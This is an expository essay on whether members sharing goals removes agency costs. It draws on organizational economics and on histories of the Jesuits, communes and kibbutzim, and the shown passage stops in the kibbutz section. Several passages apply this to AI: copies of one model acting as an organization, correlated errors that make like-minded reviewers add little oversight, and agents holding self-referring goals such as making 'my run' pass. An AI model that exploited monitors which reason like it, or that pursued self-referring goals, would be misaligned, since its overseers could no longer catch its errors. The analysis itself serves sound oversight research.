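# Ideologically unified organizations as evidence on coordination among agents with shared goals

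## What shared goals can and cannot fix

Ideologically unified organizations recruit or train their members to want the same outcomes. Religious orders, communes, revolutionary parties, elite military units and militant groups are examples, though they differ a good deal in goal homogeneity, the degree to which members actually want the same thing. The practical question is how much easier an organization is to run when its members all want the same thing. This matters for artificial intelligence because many copies of one AI model might act as a single organization. On one view, such copies would have no principal-agent problem, and organizations of like-minded people are the nearest human precedent.

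Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, distinguished two kinds of obstacles to an organization's goals. Incentive problems arise because people have different goals. Coordination problems remain even when everyone has the same goal, because people must still exchange information, fit their actions together and make joint decisions, which takes time and attention.

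### Delegation and its costs

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. For example, a homeowner might hire a builder to renovate her kitchen while she is abroad. She wants sound work at a low price, but he wants his fee and some time off.

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defined agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the agent in line, through budgets, pay schemes and operating rules as well as inspection. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, as when a builder fitting a kitchen buys insurance against leaking pipes. The residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those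 that would have served her best. If a homeowner pays £300 for a surveyor's visits, the builder pays £200 for the insurance, and the finished kitchen is worth £500 less to her than the one she would have built with his skills, the agency cost is £1,000. She could reduce the £500 loss by sending the surveyor every day, but a sensible principal stops adding visits once each one costs more than it saves.

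If the builder cared about the kitchen exactly as the homeowner does, the homeowner would no longer need the insurance policy as a guarantee of the builder's conduct, or visits to catch him cutting corners. The builder might still put the sockets on the wrong wall because nobody had told him where the kettle goes. Residual loss is defined as the gap between two decisions, whatever the motive, so read literally it includes this mistake too. People can therefore easily blame disloyalty for losses that come from ignorance, and expect too much of loyalty as a cure.

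Jensen and Meckling added that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, even one with no clear principal, and gave the co-writing of their own article as an example. The usual problem in such cases is free riding, which means enjoying a group's result while leaving the effort to others. Suppose ten people share a harvest equally, and one more day's work by any of them would add £100 to its value but cause fatigue that the worker would pay £30 to avoid. The worker's share of the gain is only £10, so a self-interested member won't work the extra day, even though it would make the group £70 better off.

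All ten members may want a full barn, yet each may still prefer that the other nine fill it. Free riding stops only when members give enough weight to what the others gain. In the example, a member gets up for work if he values each pound his comrades receive at 22 pence or more. This threshold rises to 29 pence with a hundred members and never passes 30 however large the group grows, whereas his own share of what a day's work earns shrinks towards nothing. By this arithmetic, moderate devotion is enough to solve the effort problem even in a very large group, as long as devotion does not weaken as the group grows.

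### Teams without conflict

In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, the economist Jacob Marschak (1955) set aside the question of motives by proposing to begin the study of organization with a particularly simple form, which he called a team. He and Roy Radner defined a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" in their 1972 book, the fullest treatment of the theory (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, 2006). Groves, who worked on incentives in teams in the early 1970s, observed that employees far down a hierarchy may well pursue objectives quite different from the organization's, especially when leaders lack the information to monitor them. The standard team model contains no such employees, so any problems that remain in it arise even though every member is loyal.

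In the model, each member i receives a signal yᵢ about the state of the world x, which nobody observes directly. Each member follows a decision rule that turns the signal into an action aᵢ. All members want to maximize the same payoff, ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ), on average. The designer chooses the decision rules in advance, given who will know what.

When members share a payoff, two results hold that, as Garicano and Prat note, often fail where interests conflict. Better information for any member can never lower the team's expected payoff, since he could always ignore it. And under the best set of rules, no member could improve the result by changing his own rule alone. The theory gives the value of one pattern of knowledge over another, but the cost of producing either must be supplied from outside it.

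*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) works out a case that shows how much is still lost when managers are loyal. Several managers each control one resource. Each unit of the joint product requires one unit of every resource, and anything a manager holds back has a smaller value in some other use. Each manager knows only his own supply and must decide how much to commit. With full information, they would all commit the same amount, equal to the supply of the scarcest resource. Arrow showed that without full information, the best rule is a common ceiling, where each manager commits everything he has up to the ceiling and sells the rest.

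In a numerical example of his formula, one workshop makes bicycle frames and another makes sets of wheels. A complete bicycle is worth £100, a spare frame or set of wheels is worth £25, and each workshop's daily output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the workshops never cooperate, they earn £2,500 a day on average. If each knows the other's output, they earn about £4,170. If each knows only its own, the best ceiling is 50 and they earn about £3,540. Not knowing each other's output therefore loses them more than a third of the gain from working together, even though no one shirks or lies.

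Poor communication also makes loyal people rigid. In a model by Dessein and Santos (2006), which Garicano and Prat describe, each task should suit local conditions, and other people's tasks should in turn fit with it. A message about local conditions gets through with probability p. The best response to an unusual local situation is then only a fraction of the full adjustment:

fraction = A / (A + C × m × (1 − p))

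Here A is the importance of adapting to local conditions, C is the importance of coordination, and m is the number of related tasks that other members handle. If A and C are equal, other members handle four related tasks, and half of all messages arrive, a member should make only a third of the adjustment that his own situation calls for. If nine in ten messages arrive, he should make about 70% of it. An outsider would see the first member following routine despite the facts, and might attribute this to timidity or dogma even though he is following the best rule available to him.

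### Two envoys and two ports

A smaller example shows the effect of identical information. A ship will dock at one of two ports, each equally likely beforehand. Two envoys with exactly the same goal travel separately to meet it, and they succeed only if both choose the correct port. Each has a report that is right 80% of the time, and they cannot communicate on the way.

| Arrangement | Both at the right port | At different ports | Both at the wrong port | At least one at the right port |
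|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent reports | 64% | 32% | 4% | 96% |
| Both follow one report | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Following a single report raises the success rate from 64% to 80% and eliminates disagreement, but it also makes it five times as likely that both envoys are wrong. They should share a report if the mission needs both of them. If only one needs to reach the right quay, for instance to deliver a warning, they should keep their separate reports, even though one of them will often go to the wrong quay.

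Prat (1998), in *How Homogeneous Should a Team Be?*, proved a general version of this. When members' actions are complements, meaning each is worth more if the others match it, a team whose members all receive information in the same way does at least as well as any mixed team. When actions are substitutes, meaning a second person doing the same thing adds little, the best team includes at least two types of member, given some further technical conditions. His example of the first case was the army, which trains its officers in a few schools so that they will read a situation alike. His example of the second was the university department, which avoids hiring its own graduates because researchers who search in the same place add little to each other's findings. He deliberately left incentives out of the model, so both the soldiers and the scholars do as the team requires.

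If the envoys can confer before they choose, having two independent reports makes them no more accurate, because when the reports conflict they can only toss a coin. They still succeed 80% of the time, but a conflict warns them that one report is wrong. The reports agree 68% of the time, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. Two envoys who read the same report always agree, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the report itself.

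Conferring improves accuracy once there is a third independent report. If each report is right 80% of the time, three envoys who follow the majority are right 89.6% of the time. All three reports are right in 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 38.4%. With five independent reports, the figure rises to about 94%. If the envoys all read the same report, their accuracy stays at 80% however many of them there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces this reasoning to the Marquis de Condorcet, whose 1785 theorem on majority voting assumes that voters are competent and independent. Common training can raise competence while destroying independence, and counting the votes doesn't show which effect is larger.

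The same arithmetic applies to checking. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a bad project 20% of the time. If two reviewers must both approve and they err independently, they let through 4% of bad projects, though they also turn away more good ones. If the second reviewer reasons exactly like the first, the figure stays at 20%, and the organization pays a second salary for no added protection. Correlated errors are errors that several agents make together because they learned or reason alike, and a leader who relies on like-minded inspectors has little defence against them.

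### Four kinds of sameness

People who call an organization "unified" may have any of four things in mind.

Sharing goals is the kind of sameness that team theory assumes. Both envoys want someone to meet the ship, so neither has a reason to lie in his report or sleep through the morning, which lowers agency costs.

People with identical ends can still disagree about means. One envoy may be sure that they must hire horses, and the other that only a boat will arrive in time. When a leader and a member disagree in this way, their preferences diverge because they want different things done. Devotion can make this worse. A hired messenger who doesn't care about the mission will take the boat if the fee is right, but an envoy who would die for the mission has a reason to disobey if he believes the boat will ruin it. Mello and Ruckes modelled a related trade-off in team composition. In their model,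 mixed teams have more varied information sources and decide better if members can speak openly, but their members more often disagree over the course of action and then put in less effort.

Long shared training teaches people to interpret facts alike, but it doesn't give them the same facts. Two officers from one academy will interpret the same campfires identically, but they will see different campfires if they stand on opposite sides of the hill. An organization can therefore suffer from dispersed knowledge and correlated errors at once. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, note that AI agents working on parts of one task have separate context windows (the limited text a model can take into account at one time), so each holds information its supervisor lacks. They argue that this does no harm by itself if incentives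 are fully aligned, because the agents then report truthfully. This seems to overlook that even entirely honest agents, like Arrow's managers, need time to write reports and attention to read them, and may not know which of their facts someone else needs.

Indexical goals are goals that refer to their holder. Two envoys who each want "the treaty to be signed" are allies, but if each wants "to be the one who signs the treaty", they are rivals even though the same words describe both their aims. The same is true of two officers who each want to command the regiment, or two AI agents that each aim at "my run should pass". Identically worded goals are therefore evidence of a common interest only after one has checked whom the words refer to.

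### What a fair test needs

Famous unified organizations are famous because they did remarkable things, so their success alone doesn't show that shared goals helped. Showing that requires comparing them with less united organizations that had the same task, similar circumstances and similar resources. Even then, other explanations are possible. Strict organizations attract unusual people, who might have worked hard anywhere. Victory can produce unity as well as result from it. Many of these organizations also watched their members closely, which may explain their good performance. If shared goals lower agency costs, a unified organization should achieve the same results with less inspection and fewer guarantees, or better results with the same amount, so a test has to measure these safeguards as well as results.

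The test must also count the failures. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a type of organization only by those that lasted long enough to be studied. Suppose that of a hundred fervent communities, ten grow to a thousand members each and ninety collapse, while of a hundred ordinary ones, fifty survive with two hundred members each. The surviving fervent communities are five times as large as the surviving ordinary ones, but the average across all those founded is a hundred members in both groups, so fervour has affected only the spread. Historians have difficulty counting the failures because collapsed communities leave few archives, while those that prosper keep theirs and often write their own histories.

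## The Society of Jesus, 1540 to 1773

Ignatius of Loyola, a Basque former soldier, and nine companions formed the Society of Jesus, which the pope approved as a Catholic religious order in 1540. Its members, the Jesuits, preached, heard confessions, ran schools and worked as missionaries from Paraguay to Japan. The order is a useful first case because it chose and trained its men carefully, sent many of them far from their superiors, and kept its records. Historians can therefore see how far formation, the long shaping of a recruit's beliefs, habits and loyalties, replaced supervision.

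### Making a Jesuit

Ignatius judged an applicant by his usefulness to the order's purpose of saving its members' souls and other people's. Nolan (2018), in *For this institute, for the divine glory*, contrasts this with the early monastic founders, who mainly tested whether a man sincerely wanted to save his own soul. A Jesuit also needed the character and skills for public work. The examiner asked an applicant about his faith, prayer habits and health, and whether he was married or a slave. Homicide, public disgrace, illness, or having worn another order's habit for even one day could count against him. Ignatius took the last as a sign of inconstancy. He also advised against admitting "very difficult" men, even if joining would do them good.

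Novices lived apart at first, and superiors read their letters and discouraged outside contact. The order sent them out to nurse the sick or travel as beggars, which showed how they behaved outside a cloister. Each novice made the Spiritual Exercises, a course of guided prayer and self-examination that Ignatius designed to last about thirty days.

One aim of the Exercises was "indifference", by which Ignatius meant freedom from attachments that distort a choice. He compared this attitude to the centre of a pair of scales, ready to tip whichever way served God better. Inside an organization, indifference works against indexical goals, which are goals defined by reference to the person who holds them. A man who doesn't mind whether he or a colleague becomes professor of theology has no reason to undermine the colleague. Ignatius supported the attitude with rules, such as one that barred lay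 brothers from seeking more learning than they had on entry.

The same teaching could lead a superior to treat a practical complaint as a spiritual fault. In 1555 Bartolomeo Romano, an overworked student at Ferrara, hoped for a transfer. Ignatius replied that Romano's unrest came from his own lack of humility, obedience and prayer, and that he would be no happier elsewhere. Ignatius may have been right about Romano, but a superior who reads every complaint this way will learn little about overwork.

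For a future priest, formation had these stages:

| Stage | Usual length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Novitiate | Two years | Testing, the Spiritual Exercises, then first vows |
| Studies | About three years of philosophy and four of theology | Training for the priesthood, with some years of school teaching in between |
| Third probation | About one year | A return to prayer and humble work after the years of study |
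| Final vows | No fixed date | Superiors assigned a permanent grade |

The first vows, of poverty, chastity and obedience, bound the member for life, but the order could still dismiss him. At final vows, some priests became professed fathers and took a fourth vow, of obedience to the pope concerning missions. Other priests became spiritual coadjutors, who assisted the professed fathers. Lay brothers, called temporal coadjutors, did practical work. The Spanish Jesuit Juan de Mariana complained that waiting for final vows with no set date caused great distress and drove many men away. *Governance in the Society of Jesus 1540-1773* (Friedrich, 2009) examines his criticisms at length.

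Veteran Jesuits were alike partly through selection, because those who reached final vows had passed up many chances to leave and their superiors had often had the chance to dismiss them but kept them. The long wait for final vows may also have acted as a costly signal, a sacrifice that the uncommitted would avoid. As Nolan notes, however, an order's rules and constitutions show what its founder hoped for, and individual houses may have done something else.

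### Government by letter

The superior general held office for life and appointed the provincials, who ran the order's provinces, and the rectors, who ran its colleges. A general congregation of provincials and elected delegates chose him. It met rarely, usually for that purpose, whereas older orders such as the Cistercians held regular chapters with a real share in government. From 1558 four assistants, each responsible for a large region, advised the general in Rome. The order added a fifth in 1608 and a sixth in 1755.

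The Jesuit general stayed in Rome and governed by letter, whereas the heads of many other orders toured their houses. Ignatius developed this system with his secretary, Juan de Polanco. A rector reported on his college to both the general and his provincial. The consultors, who were official advisers to a superior, sent their own reports. The provincial travelled from house to house and wrote about what he saw, and the general could also send a visitor, an inspector with delegated powers. In Rome the general, his secretary and the assistants met regularly to discuss the letters. Friedrich concludes from the minutes that they did read them. When they had too little information, they postponed the decision and reprimanded the local official.

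Superiors judged people in two further ways. Before giving a man a grade or an office, they collected *informationes*, written assessments of him. Each Jesuit also gave his superior an account of conscience, normally at least once a year, describing his temptations, inclinations and difficulties so that the superior could guide him and give him suitable work. Few principals learn so much about an agent's motives. But the account depended on trust, and the superior also influenced the man's next post, which gave an ambitious Jesuit a reason to be less than frank. These conversations left so little trace in the administrative letters that historians can hardly tell how much they affected decisions.

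The system's main strength was that its reports overlapped. If a rector hid a debt, Rome might still hear of it from a consultor or the provincial. Friedrich found that officials in Rome compared reports and used the differences between them to direct local superiors. But the sources were not always independent. For the annual letters, the personnel lists and the *informationes*, the provincial compiled and corrected documents that local men had written, so a regional report could repeat a local mistake.

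The general in Rome also could not force local superiors to write honestly. If they withheld or manipulated their letters, or a war stopped the post, he still had his powers but no longer knew where to use them. Even in the small province of Flandro-Belgica, roughly modern Belgium, letters failed to reach a provincial only a few miles away because he moved so often. An exchange of letters between Rome and East Asia took years, so missionaries there had to make decisions and explain them afterward.

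A common formation should have been most valuable when a superior couldn't check a decision, because he then needed a man who would choose as he would. Ignatius kept the stated aim of "helping souls" broad enough to fit any situation. The general's staff did not use their information to plan much further ahead. Friedrich found few medium-term plans in the records, although some may have existed and left no record, and he describes many decisions as muddling through. A handful of generalists dealt with everything from theology to school policy, and they rarely combined the provincial reports into a picture of the whole order.

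### Why believers needed so much reporting

Polanco answered this question in 1547. He wrote that a method which did some good in one region might do far more in another, and that without constant news from everywhere the superiors were like blind men in the dark. Arrow's managers, who share one aim but don't know one another's supplies, face the same difficulty. Even if every Jesuit had fully shared the order's goals, someone would still have had to decide whether the next mathematician should go to Lisbon or Beijing.

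Letters also helped keep the members' goals alike. For many Jesuits, according to Friedrich, incoming mail was one of the few direct signs that the order existed anywhere else. Stories of distant successes encouraged affection between members and helped recruit missionaries. Friedrich describes unity as something the Jesuits had to keep working at, especially against growing national loyalties. Maintaining shared goals thus took continuing effort beyond the original training.

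Some of the reporting, however, was clearly a form of monitoring. Superiors wanted several accounts of the same house and several confidential assessments of the same man, and used standard forms and questionnaires to limit what a local writer could leave out. Claudio Acquaviva, general from 1581 to 1615, told superiors to examine their administrative performance in daily meditation, as Jesuits already examined their consciences.

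Friedrich judges that the order produced more paperwork than many comparable institutions, whereas one would expect less if devotion had made inspection unnecessary. But the volume overstates how much the order distrusted its members, because most letters dealt with money, people and local circumstances. Polanco took the correspondence of merchant firms as a model, and such firms had to coordinate distant offices whatever their agents felt about the business. The records are consistent with the view that the order depended on both belief and supervision, but they cannot establish how much supervision an equally scattered body of less committed men would have needed.

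### Growth and the Guaraní missions

The order grew from ten men in 1540 to about 1,000 by the death of Ignatius in 1556, about 13,000 by 1615 and more than 22,000 by the middle of the eighteenth century. It opened its first college for lay pupils at Messina in 1548, and had about 370 colleges by 1615 and nearly 670 by 1749. Membership rose by over 4% a year between 1556 and 1615 but by only about 0.4% a year after that.

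These totals are weak evidence of efficiency. Towns, bishops and princes wanted schools and paid for many of the colleges, so the growth partly reflects demand for education. The Capuchins, a Franciscan reform movement that began in the 1520s, grew faster with a different way of life and government, and had more than 30,000 friars by the middle of the eighteenth century.

A more careful comparison comes from South America, where starting in 1609 the Jesuits founded thirty lasting missions among the Guaraní in what are now Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. The missions had more than 120,000 inhabitants at their peak. The Jesuits taught boys and girls reading, writing and arithmetic, and trained adults in crafts such as masonry, wood carving and embroidery. *The Mission* (Valencia Caicedo, 2019) reports that education in these areas remains 10% to 15% higher about 250 years after the Jesuits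 left.

In the 2017 version of the paper, he used data from 578 municipalities in five states across the three countries, and estimated an equation of this form:

education = α + β × (distance to nearest mission) + γ × (geography and climate) + (country or state effect) + error

A negative β means that education falls with distance from a mission. In Brazil, being 100 kilometres closer was associated with about 0.67 more years of schooling, where the average was about five. Incomes near the missions were about 10% higher. The association with literacy was larger in the Argentine census of 1895 and the Brazilian census of 1920 than it is in recent data. He chose a region where one indigenous people had lived, and so avoided mistaking older differences between peoples for effects of the missions.

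The Jesuits may simply have chosen better land. To test this, Valencia Caicedo looked at missions they founded but abandoned by 1659, and found no comparable benefit nearby. The test is imperfect because the main threat to the abandoned missions was Portuguese slave raiders, so those places were probably more dangerous from the start. However, his main results hardly changed when he controlled for distance from the line dividing the Spanish and Portuguese empires, which the raiders crossed.

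He also compared the Jesuit missions with those that the Franciscans had founded nearby from 1580 onwards. In the available population records, missions of both orders started with about 1,500 people on average. By 1730 the Jesuit missions had almost three times that number, while the Franciscan ones had grown little. Modern literacy and income were no higher near the Franciscan missions than farther away. When he included the distances to both kinds of mission in one equation, the benefit of being near a Jesuit mission remained, and places near Franciscan missions appeared to do worse. He advised caution about this last result because the two distances are highly correlated.

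The comparison provides little evidence about unity of goals. Members of both orders had taken religious vows and wanted to convert as many people as possible. Valencia Caicedo attributes the result to the Jesuits' greater emphasis on schooling and technical training. The Jesuits also settled further from colonial towns and won lower taxes and labour tribute for their missions, while the Franciscans were more open to the *encomienda*, a system that gave colonists a claim on indigenous labour. Any of these differences could affect prosperity even if the missionaries in each order agreed with one another equally strongly.

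Evidence from Mexico makes it even harder to attribute the missions' lasting benefits to Jesuit unity. Waldinger (2016), cited by Valencia Caicedo, found that the missions of mendicant orders such as the Franciscans had lasting educational benefits there. The Jesuits in Mexico concentrated on educating the capital's elite and spent little on frontier missions. They had the same formation, vows and general as the Jesuits in Paraguay, so what they chose to do in each place seems to have mattered more than how united they were.

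Wirtz (2013), in *Governance and Missionary Effectiveness of the Company of Jesus*, argues that the order's government was decisive for its early missionary effectiveness, largely because it influenced how members thought and behaved. He singles out the vow of obedience to the pope, the general's strong authority, and the spirit that each generation acquired through the Spiritual Exercises. Of the three, this spirit is the most plausible source of success in distant missions. An early Guaraní mission had only one or two priests, who had to rely on what they had already learned. Detailed direction from Rome is a less likely cause, given the slow post and the lack of medium-term planning.

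Jesuit government was much the same in Paraguay and Mexico, so it can't explain why the results there differed. It may have helped in both places, but these comparisons don't show that it was decisive.

### Disputes over means

The order's founders already disagreed about how to run it. One of them, Nicolás Bobadilla, showed little interest in Ignatius's letters because he preferred a travelling life with fewer rules. Later, some of the assistants in Rome challenged the generals they were supposed to advise.

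The most serious revolt came from Spain. In the 1580s and 1590s a group of Jesuits now known as the memorialists sent complaints, often anonymously, to King Philip II, the Inquisition and the pope. They wanted to limit the general's power, and some asked for a Spanish commissary largely independent of Rome. Pope Clement VIII ordered a general congregation, which met in 1593 and 1594. It upheld Acquaviva's government and the general's life tenure, and condemned the memorialists. It also barred men of Jewish or Muslim descent from joining, although Ignatius had accepted such recruits. Ancestry does not measure a man's commitment to the order's purpose, so this rule made members more alike in a way that had no clear bearing on agency costs.

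Mariana had stood unsuccessfully for election to this congregation. In a critique that he began in 1605, he argued that Rome was too far away and that the general did not know the people or circumstances he ruled on. He wrote that nobody could govern 10,000 men the way one governs 600. He thought the *informationes* were so unreliable that the Roman archive deserved to be burned. He wanted regular congregations and stronger provincial assemblies, partly because a group knows more than one man. Unlike Polanco, who had believed that good letters could overcome distance, Mariana thought that no letter could replace knowledge gained on the spot.

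Mariana also doubted that devotion had removed the need for incentives. Jesuits were supposed to seek only God's glory, but he held that fear and hope still moved them, and that no other organization rewarded virtue less. He described the professed fathers, the coadjutors and the rectors as struggling against one another like the ranks of any other body. They often quarreled over their own grade or office, which a shared religious purpose does not settle. Friedrich accepts that Mariana exaggerated but considers much of his diagnosis perceptive. Opponents of the Jesuits published the critique in 1625, after Mariana's death, and General Muzio Vitelleschi ordered members to burn their copies or hand them in.

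Most of these critics shared the order's religious aim but disagreed about how best to pursue it. The Spanish critics were a partial exception. Mariana was strongly attached to his country and its monarchy, and a commissary would have served both the crown's wish for influence and the desire for better local decisions. A leader in Rome could not easily tell the two motives apart, especially when complaints arrived through the king.

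In the dispute over Chinese rites, missionaries argued about what they could permit without betraying their purpose. Matteo Ricci, a Jesuit who entered China in 1583, let converts keep honouring their ancestors and Confucius because he regarded the ceremonies as mainly civil. His successor as head of the mission, Niccolò Longobardo, had doubts about his methods and opposed his use of traditional Chinese words for God. Dominican and Franciscan missionaries later attacked the rites as idolatry. Both sides wanted the Chinese to become genuine Christians, but they disagreed about what the ceremonies meant to participants.

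Rome's first rulings depended on who described the rites. In 1645 it prohibited them as a Dominican, Juan Bautista de Morales, had described them, and in 1656 it permitted them based on the Jesuit Martino Martini's description. In 1700 the Jesuits in Beijing obtained a statement from the Kangxi emperor supporting their interpretation. But Pope Clement XI ruled against the rites in 1704 and again in 1715, and in 1742 Benedict XIV confirmed the ban and required missionaries to swear to obey it. Many Jesuits had resisted or delayed despite the order's special vow to the pope, because they believed that obeying would ruin the mission the papacy had sent them on.

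None of these quarrels broke up the order. The Franciscans had argued so long about how strictly to live in poverty that Pope Leo X divided them into separate orders in 1517. The Jesuits' long probation and power to dismiss members may have helped to prevent a schism. The popes also helped, because they repeatedly backed the general and could deny recognition to a breakaway group.

Outside pressure ended the order. Portugal expelled the Jesuits in 1759, France suppressed the order in 1764, and Spain expelled them from its territories in 1767. By 1768 none remained in the Guaraní missions. Under pressure from the Catholic monarchies, Pope Clement XIV dissolved the whole order in 1773. Jesuits survived for a time in Prussia under Frederick the Great and in Russia under Catherine the Great, neither of whom was Catholic, and Pope Pius VII restored the order in 1814.

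## Communes, kibbutzim and strict churches

The sacrifices that strict churches and communes demand may work as costly signals, like the Jesuits' long wait for final vows. Members often make these sacrifices every day for life. There have been hundreds of communes, so researchers could compare religious with secular ones and count many that collapsed. Kibbutzim also provide evidence on whether believers keep sharing equally when some could earn much more elsewhere.

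### How a strict rule can raise commitment

Some groups require their members to dress oddly, give up ordinary pleasures or avoid outsiders, though these practices produce nothing useful in themselves. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that rational people could still benefit from such rules. He developed the argument in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994).

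Iannaccone treated a church as a club in which each member gains from the others' effort. A service is better when everyone sings, and the sick are better off when many people visit them. These shared benefits attract free riders. A church can't easily measure effort, but it can see whether a man wears a required hat. If the hat makes its wearers unwelcome elsewhere, people who want to spend most of their time outside the church leave. The members who stay find outside activities less rewarding, so they give the church more of their time.

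A numerical example shows both effects. Half the members of a large church are devout and half are casual. Each member has ten free hours a week and values an hour spent outside the church at £10. A devout member values his first six hours of church activity at £12 each and any further hours at £8 each. A casual member values his first two hours at £12 each and the rest at £4 each. Each member also gains £3 for every hour the average member gives, but the church is too large for one member's hours to change the average noticeably. The church then adopts a dress code that halves the value of a member's outside hours to £5 each.

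| | Before the dress code | After the dress code |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a devout member gives | 6 | 10 |
| Hours a casual member gives | 2 | None, because he leaves |
| Average hours per member | 4 | 10 |
| Weekly value to a devout person | £124 | £134 |
| Weekly value to a casual person | £116 | £100 outside the church (£94 if he stayed) |

The dress code makes the devout better off even though it gives them nothing directly. Before the code, a devout member stopped at six hours because a seventh hour was worth £8 to him in church and £10 elsewhere. But that hour would also have brought the other members £3 in total, so the members as a group lost out when he stopped. The code removes this loss and drives away the people who were lowering the average. The remaining members want more similar things because the others have left, not because anyone's beliefs have changed.

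The rule can also do harm. If each devout member had to spend two hours a week outside the church, perhaps at a job, strict membership would be worth only £122 to him, less than the £124 he had before. Even in the first version, the casual members lose more than the devout gain. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the dress code resembles a bonding cost, because the members bear it and their leaders have to monitor them less.

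Iannaccone tested the model on answers to an American social survey from 1986 to 1990. *Does It Pay To Pray?* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) reports that, after he controlled for demographic differences, members of stricter churches attended, gave and prayed more on average. These results fit the model, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people who believe strongly are more likely both to accept strict rules and to pray often. If so, removing the rules might change little.

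A team of economists that included Iannaccone designed a laboratory experiment to separate the effect of a group's rules from that of its beliefs, excluding ideology, unusual tastes and outcast identities (Oxford University Press blog, 2013). Players divided money between themselves and a group, and could choose to join groups in which their private investments earned less. Free riders tended to avoid these groups, and the lower private return gave those who joined more reason to invest in the group. Sacrifice can therefore raise cooperation among strangers who share no creed, though the experiment doesn't show that it would hold a community together for years.

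Competition over sacrifice can also become wasteful. Eli Berman studied Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose communities provide charity and mutual insurance. Ruffle and Sosis summarize his argument that government subsidies made membership more attractive, which led members to make larger sacrifices to prove their commitment. Men stayed in religious study and out of paid work until age 40 on average, far longer than ultra-Orthodox men abroad.

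The model also does not easily explain why many old, large churches relax their rules. One answer is that they recruit mostly through their members' children, so they have less need to screen strangers. Strictness would then matter most for new groups and those that rely on converts.

### Religious and secular communes

Nineteenth-century records suggest that religious communes in the United States lasted much longer than secular ones. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a study of 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900, in which 63% of the religious communes lasted at least ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. If the risk of collapse had been the same every year, about 4.5% of the surviving religious communes and 16% of the surviving secular ones would have failed each year.

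The anthropologist Richard Sosis found a similar gap among 200 communes of the same century. He and Eric Bressler then asked whether members' sacrifices explained it. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), they used historical documents to record the constraints and ritual requirements that 83 communes had imposed on their members, such as celibacy, bans on meat or alcohol, and limits on contact with outsiders. They counted these to give each commune a rough score for how much it demanded.

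Communes that demanded more of their members generally lasted longer, but when Sosis and Bressler analyzed religious and secular communes separately, they found this relationship only among the religious ones.

A pure signalling account does not easily explain this. If sacrifice worked only by keeping out the uncommitted, a ban on meat should have helped an atheist commune last as much as it helped a Christian one. The religious communes seem to have had something else that made sacrifice useful. People may be more willing to keep making a sacrifice when they believe God asks it of them. Members of a secular commune can argue about whether giving up meat serves any purpose, and they may leave over a rule they think serves none.

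The historical data also have weaknesses. A commune that lasted fifty years had more time to make rules and probably left more documents that mention them, so a long life could lead to a high score as well as result from one. Most secular communes collapsed quickly, so their lifespans varied less and left less variation for any factor to explain.

Later research supports the idea that belief changes the value of a sacrifice. *Why Aren't We All Hutterites?* (Sosis, 2003) suggested that believers can bear the short-term burdens of ritual because they see them as lighter than outsiders do, partly from having grown used to them. In experiments in Spain in 2023 and the United States in 2025, Christians instead rated religious signals as more burdensome than secular people did. A survey in Mauritius asked about a Hindu festival at which participants pierce their skin and carry heavy altars. Tamil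 Hindus expected greater benefits from taking part than Christians did, especially supernatural ones, even though they thought the burden was high. A free rider who expects no such benefit has less reason to take part.

LEVYNA, a Czech laboratory that studies religion, described three experiments with more than 2,200 participants. Signals that required a sacrifice separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly when people had to decide quickly. A selfish person with time to calculate may decide that a sacrifice is worth making for what he can later take from the group. An organization should therefore trust a test less if applicants know what it is and can prepare for it.

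Bader and colleagues challenged the importance of religion itself. They took communes from a 1995 directory of American "intentional communities" and traced which still existed in 2000. Of 454 communes whose fate they could establish, 85 had disbanded. About 86% of the religious communes had survived, compared with 78% of the others. They then estimated how several characteristics affected the odds of survival at once, using the 233 communes with complete information. Their coefficients imply these effects:

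| Characteristic | Odds of survival multiplied by | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Owning all its land | 2.5 | Yes |
| Having twice as many residents | 1.4 | Yes |
| Being one year older | 1.08 | Yes |
| Having a religious path | 1.5 | No |
| Charging a fee to join | 2.0 | No |
| Being in the countryside | 2.1 | No |
| Sharing income | 0.45 | No |

Bader and colleagues concluded that religion had no direct effect and that earlier researchers had almost always been wrong about it. Their figures don't support so firm a conclusion. Being religious multiplied a commune's odds of survival by about 1.8 before they added the controls and by about 1.5 afterwards, but by then they had lost nearly half of the sample and could no longer distinguish the effect from chance. The same is true of joining fees and rural life, which they had expected to put off free riders. Income sharing was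 associated with lower odds of survival, so the most demanding form of economic unity may have shortened a commune's life.

Their sample also contained few of the strictest groups. The directory left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, and an estimated 700 communes refused to be listed. The typical group in it had about 18 members. Groups could define "community" for themselves, so an urban house of vegetarians counted alongside a Christian farm. The results are good evidence that land, size and age matter, but weak evidence about the effects of strictness in very strict groups.

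Agreeing on a way of life did not settle how to run a commune. A New Age community in Colorado, founded to live simply and close to nature, told researchers that it had failed partly because of "improper leadership" and the lack of a procedure for resolving conflicts. Personal ties may also hold people in a commune more strongly than its doctrine does. Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who studied communes in the 1960s and 1970s, found that members whom many others said they loved were much less likely to leave, and that this predicted departure better than any other single measure in his data.

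### Equal pay in the kibbutz

A kibbutz is an Israeli commune whose members traditionally own everything together. Jewish settlers founded the first, Degania, in 1909, and by the early 2000s about 270 kibbutzim had roughly 124,000 members. Most kibbutzim are secular and began with socialist and Zionist ideals. In the traditional model, an eye surgeon who works in Tel Aviv and a dishwasher in the communal dining hall receive the same income. An average kibbutz has about 460 members, so a member who earns an extra 460 shekels for the community gets about one shekel back.

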